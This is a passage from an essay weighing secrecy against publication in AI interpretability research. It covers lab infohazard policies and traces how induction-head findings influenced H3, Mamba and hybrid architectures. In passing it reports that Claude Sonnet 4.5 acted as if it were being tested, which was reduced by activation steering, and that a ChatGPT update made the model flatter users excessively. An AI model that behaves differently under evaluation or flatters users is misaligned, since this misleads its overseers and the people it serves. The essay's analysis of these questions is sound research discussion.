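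Shovelain and McKernon concede that if careful researchers leave the field, commercial ones may carry on with less caution. They expect this effect to be small because commercial researchers already vastly outnumber the others. But if they are right about the numbers, withholding one group's results may also achieve little, since somebody else could soon make the same discovery.

### Secrecy in practice

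Conjecture, a London AI company, wrote rules for secrecy before either Soares or Hobbhahn and Chan published their posts. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and divides projects into secret, private and public ones. Each secret project has a list of everyone who knows about it, and one coordinator knows all the secrets. Staff can publish a private project only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Staff must also hide the company's interest in training techniques that other people have already published, because that interest could draw attention to the techniques.

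Conjecture hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules, so that they could trust each other with secrets. This is close to the network Soares wants, but by the company's own arithmetic it would be hard to run. If each of *n* people independently keeps every secret with probability *p*, the chance that all of them do is *p* to the power *n*. For 30 people, that chance is 74% if each is 99% reliable, 21% at 95% and 4% at 90%.

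Soares would ideally want a large community. If it had 200 members who were each 99% reliable, the chance of no leak would be about 13%. At 99.9% reliability, it would be 82%. If only five people were told about each finding, 99% reliability would be enough for a 95% chance of secrecy, but members would lose much of the free exchange that was supposed to make closure tolerable. The calculation somewhat overstates the problem because it counts any leak as a complete failure, when a secret kept for two years still delays its misuse by two years.

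Independent researchers are a further difficulty. Asked how sharing within a trusted group would work across organisations, Payor said he mostly meant keeping results within a single research group. He wondered about a version of LessWrong where authors choose their readers, perhaps with legal agreements, but couldn't picture it working. Lucius suggested starting with honour-based non-disclosure agreements, so that people would form the habits before urgently needing them.

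Conjecture admits that people usually can't tell in advance which leaks would do serious harm, so it makes secret any new technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities. Nanda drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty.

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, adopted differential publishing by name in *Security at Apollo Research* (Apollo Research, 2023). Every new project began as secret, and Hobbhahn, its director, normally decided when to relax that, though the organisation promised an active effort to publish whatever it considered safe. Such caution can make hiring harder. In August 2023 Apollo Research advertised for people to work on a new approach to interpretability that it wasn't yet discussing in public.

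*The First Year Of Apollo Research* (Apollo Research, 2024) reports that the organization didn't share its interpretability work for the first six months because it feared advancing capabilities. The lack of outside feedback was a bigger drawback than Apollo had expected. It wasn't sure whether the decision had been right given what it knew at the time, but it planned to be more open and to invite criticism earlier. The new method it eventually published, apparently the one it had withheld, gave mostly negative results. Apollo also concluded that it had moved on to large models before it was sure the method worked on small ones, a mistake that outside critics might have caught.

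This is only one case, and secrecy may have been reasonable even if the result turned out to be harmless. But it does show that the downside of secrecy is certain and comes early, while the benefit depends on the research succeeding. Most new methods fail, so an organisation that keeps everything secret by default will bear that downside many times for each dangerous finding it keeps from spreading.

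Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) still gives every new project the highest level of privacy and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to lower it.

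## Has interpretability research made AI systems more capable?

How heavy that burden of proof should be depends partly on whether interpretability findings have already helped people build stronger models. If they have, Apollo's caution looks sensible, and Olah's own 2019 reasoning would call for more care. The most debated case began with a discovery about how transformers copy text.

### Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos

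In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is how a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Induction heads let a transformer predict "Potter" after "Harry" when "Harry Potter" occurred earlier in the text. A head in one layer labels each token (a word or piece of a word) with the token before it, so "Potter" is labeled "Harry". An induction head in a later layer then finds a token whose label matches the current token and copies it.

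Other researchers were looking for a cheaper replacement for attention. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead keeps a summary of fixed size, the state, and updates it as each token arrives:

*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ  and  *y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

Here *u* is the incoming token (as numbers), *x* is the state, and *y* is the output. Training sets the four matrices. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse than transformers at language.

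Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used Olsson's work to investigate why. They trained tiny two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears among random letters, and when it reappears at the end, the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and, when one of the letters appears again, must give the number paired with it. Existing state space models did poorly on both tasks. Fu's team concluded that these models were poor at retaining a particular token and at comparing tokens in different places.

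The team then designed a layer, H3, to do both. It chains two state space models, one that stores the last few tokens and one that can hold a token for the rest of the text. Multiplications between them let the layer store a number only if the right letter came just before it, and output the number when that letter appears again.

| Model | Induction task (% correct) | Associative recall (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
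|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Fu and colleagues compared models of about 125 million parameters each on web text. H3 nearly matched the transformer, and a hybrid that kept two attention layers scored one point lower than the transformer. At 2.7 billion parameters, the hybrid still had a lower perplexity than a transformer of the same size (5.4 against 5.7 on another collection of text). A 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer.

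Much of the hybrid's lead would probably have come without Anthropic's paper. Gated State Spaces, an earlier design that failed both artificial tasks, also beat the transformer once it had two attention layers, and H3 improved on its perplexity by only 0.2 points. The associative recall task came from a 2016 paper unrelated to induction heads. The tasks were also only a rough predictor of performance on real text, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both but had a lower perplexity. The best evidence that interpretability helped is the pure H3 model, where testing on the tasks revealed a specific fault and a layer designed to fix it lowered perplexity by three points.

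### The argument over H3

The *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* says that H3 and its successor Hyena will probably not bring advanced AI much closer, and doubts that this kind of architecture will become the state of the art. It still treats H3 as a reason to take the downsides of publishing more seriously, because H3 showed that better understanding can lead to better models. It calls publication "both pretty risky, and extremely valuable" and doesn't settle on either side.

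Lawrence Chan replied that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Other researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as models grew. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs that build in human insight. Chan didn't conclude that everything was safe to publish. He wrote that so few capability advances last that each case is weak evidence, and that a single lasting one could matter a great deal.

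Another participant said interpretability had contributed as little to alignment as to capabilities. He knew of only one new alignment method that had come from interpretability, activation addition, which steers a model by adding a pattern to its activations. Others mentioned a similar technique that came from research on a model trained to play the board game Othello. Interpretability's record on alignment looks better now. The subtraction that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 act less as if it were being tested is closely related to activation addition, and a developer used it to check a model before release.

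### From Hyena and Mamba to today's hybrids

Chan's reply was reasonable when he wrote it, but models based on the designs that followed H3 have since grown very large. Tri Dao, who co-led the H3 work, also co-wrote the papers on Hyena and Mamba.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) acknowledged the most influence from interpretability research. The team chose test tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", made them harder, and used them to work out which properties of attention a replacement would need. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less computation. But it hardly improved on H3. When Albert Gu and Dao later trained the two under the same conditions, Hyena's perplexity was 10.24 and H3's was 10.30.

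Mamba (Gu and Dao, 2023) was the larger step. Earlier state space models treated every token in the same way. Gu and Dao made several of the model's parameters depend on the current token, so that it could store some tokens and ignore others. They call this selection, and write that they based it on intuition from two artificial tasks, induction and selective copying. Adding selection to H3's design cut its perplexity from 10.30 to 8.95. On a set of standard language tests, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3%, against 61.7% for a transformer with 6.9 billion.

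Researchers would probably have developed selection without interpretability research. Gu and Dao prove that the gates in older recurrent networks, which control how much a network remembers at each step, are a special case of selection. The selective copying task was also a variation on an older memory test for recurrent networks. Researchers had already tried limited forms of selection in state space models, but the main obstacle was speed, because selection rules out the shortcut that made those models fast to train. Gu and Dao solved this engineering problem without drawing on induction heads, by keeping the state in the fastest part of a graphics chip's memory.

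Even so, interpretability seems to have influenced Mamba's design. Mamba's basic block is a simplified version of H3's. *Towards Universality* (2024) examined trained models and found that Mamba and transformers perform induction with the same algorithm. In Mamba, a short convolution (an operation that mixes neighbouring tokens) attaches information about one token to the next. H3's designers had used the part of their layer that stores the last few tokens for the same purpose.

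Mamba solved the induction task perfectly on sequences of a million tokens, 4,000 times longer than those it was trained on. But larger models built only from Mamba layers were weak at copying from their context and learning from examples in it. Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA found this through ordinary performance tests, and in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) they tried to fix it by adding a few attention layers. The Israeli company AI21 Labs noticed the same weakness and suggested in *Jamba* (2024) that pure Mamba lacked induction heads. It found 12 in its own hybrid. Interpretability helped explain why the hybrid worked, but H3 and Gated State Spaces had already shown that mixing the two kinds of layer was a good idea.

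NVIDIA has since made hybrids its standard design. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with 31.6 billion parameters, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) one with 550 billion, about 200 times as many as the largest H3 model. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the 120-billion-parameter Super model solves 51.78% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and runs 2.34 times as fast as a Qwen model of similar size. Some of that speed comes from other techniques, such as storing numbers less precisely. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company says it uses mostly Mamba layers because their memory use stays constant as a text gets longer, while attention's keeps growing.

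Chan's reply therefore needs correcting. At least among models that anyone can download, an architecture whose designers credit interpretability has lasted at scale, and the case study's writer was also too quick to doubt its prospects. But Chan was right that H3 itself mattered little. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) treats it as the best of the designs that selection replaced a year later. The parts that lasted were mostly selection, fast code and a few layers of ordinary attention. Anthropic's paper gave a capable team a good test to aim at, and may have saved it some time. Each generation of the architecture has also drawn less on interpretability. *Mamba-3* (2026) attributes its improvements to the mathematics of state space models.

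### Attention sinks

Potts counts H3 among interpretability's successes, along with the research on attention sinks. Xiao, Tian and colleagues came across the sinks while trying to make chatbots cheaper to run in very long conversations (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2023). Keeping only the most recent tokens is the obvious way to save memory, but models failed as soon as the first few tokens of the text were dropped.

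They looked at where the models directed their attention and found that those first tokens were the sinks. A head's attention scores must add up to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere. The first tokens can take this unneeded attention because every later token can attend to them. A Llama 2 model had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those four with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

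Keeping four extra tokens allowed models to run steadily across 4 million tokens, up to 22.2 times as fast as the best workable alternative. Looking inside a model produced a clear but limited practical gain here. The model still loses everything that drops out of its recent window, so it needs less compute but can't use a longer text. Someone else would probably have found the fix soon. Xiao and colleagues cite a proposal from the same year to let attention scores add up to less than one, and note that researchers trying to compress models had observed something similar.

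Researchers found a later improvement to attention by trial and error, and analysis then helped to explain why it worked. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025), written mostly by members of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared 30 variants of attention with added gates. The best one multiplied each head's output by values between 0 and 1, which lets a head contribute almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. It lowered perplexity by up to 0.2 and raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2 points. The share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and scores on a test with long texts rose by more than 10 points. Earlier research on attention sinks gave the researchers something to measure, but nothing suggests that they needed it to find the gate.

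Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to also include the careful study that led to better positional encodings, which tell a transformer where each token is. He says better encodings helped make today's very long inputs possible. A participant in the discussion with Chan listed positional encodings among the few structural additions that have lasted. On Potts's definition, interpretability has contributed to nearly every modern language model. But engineers would do such analysis whether or not safety researchers published anything, so this contribution is weak evidence about whether safety researchers should hold back.

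### Raw ability and doing what users want

Olah's own example from 2019 was a different kind of improvement. Image generators of the time often left a faint checkerboard pattern on their pictures. Olah and two colleagues had traced it to the step that enlarges an image, which painted in overlapping patches and so covered some pixels more heavily than others. Enlarging the image first and then processing it evenly removed most of the pattern. Olah called this fix the best candidate for a capabilities success from his approach. He found it striking that the fix did less for a standard benchmark than for "getting models to do what we intend".

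A gain like that is easier to welcome than a cheaper architecture, which lets a company train or run a more powerful model on the same budget. But the two kinds of gain can be hard to separate. When AI21 Labs asked its pure Mamba model to classify film reviews, the model sometimes answered "Very Good" or "3/10" instead of using the labels in its examples. The hybrid model used the right labels. Users would see the hybrid as better at following instructions, though an engineer would attribute the difference to better learning from context, which helps with almost any task.

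Current plans to use interpretability in training also aim to improve both behaviour and capability. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* calls for "proactive, intentional design" of AI systems, much like Olah's deliberate design. The company wants to trace bad behaviour to its causes and correct it precisely. It also wants "richer control over the training process itself" and more efficient distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Correcting bad behaviour would mainly make models do what users want, while more efficient distillation would make capable models cheaper for everyone. The essay reports no measured gains in training, so it is evidence only of what Goodfire intends.

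Goodfire's main example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. The company thinks better interpretability tools might have helped OpenAI follow up its testers' vague feeling that something was off. Potts is less encouraged by the episode because, as far as the public knows, OpenAI found the causes through informal analysis and fixed them by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, without examining any circuits. He had hoped interpretability would play a real part in solving a problem like this.

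### Credit, secrecy and rare large effects

A credit in a paper shows where a team says it got an idea, but not whether the team needed it. Of these cases, the comparison between the H3 and Gated State Spaces hybrids comes closest to a controlled experiment, and it covers only small models. Credits can also understate the influence of interpretability, because they leave out indirect spillover. But researchers who want the field to grow have a reason to claim as many successes for it as they can.

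The public record also omits what companies keep secret. A company that used an interpretability finding to cut its training costs would have strong commercial reasons not to disclose it, and outsiders would see only a better or cheaper model. There is therefore probably more spillover than the published cases show. However, this hidden spillover counts against publication only when a company uses findings that someone else released, not when it improves its models with its own unpublished research.

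Even a complete record might be weak evidence of how dangerous the next finding is. Suppose one finding in 50 leads to a major advance in capabilities. The chance that 40 findings would lead to none is 0.98 to the power 40, or about 45%, so a field with that level of risk could easily look harmless for years. The risk may also grow if, as Soares and Lucius expect, findings become more useful for capabilities as they become more useful for safety.
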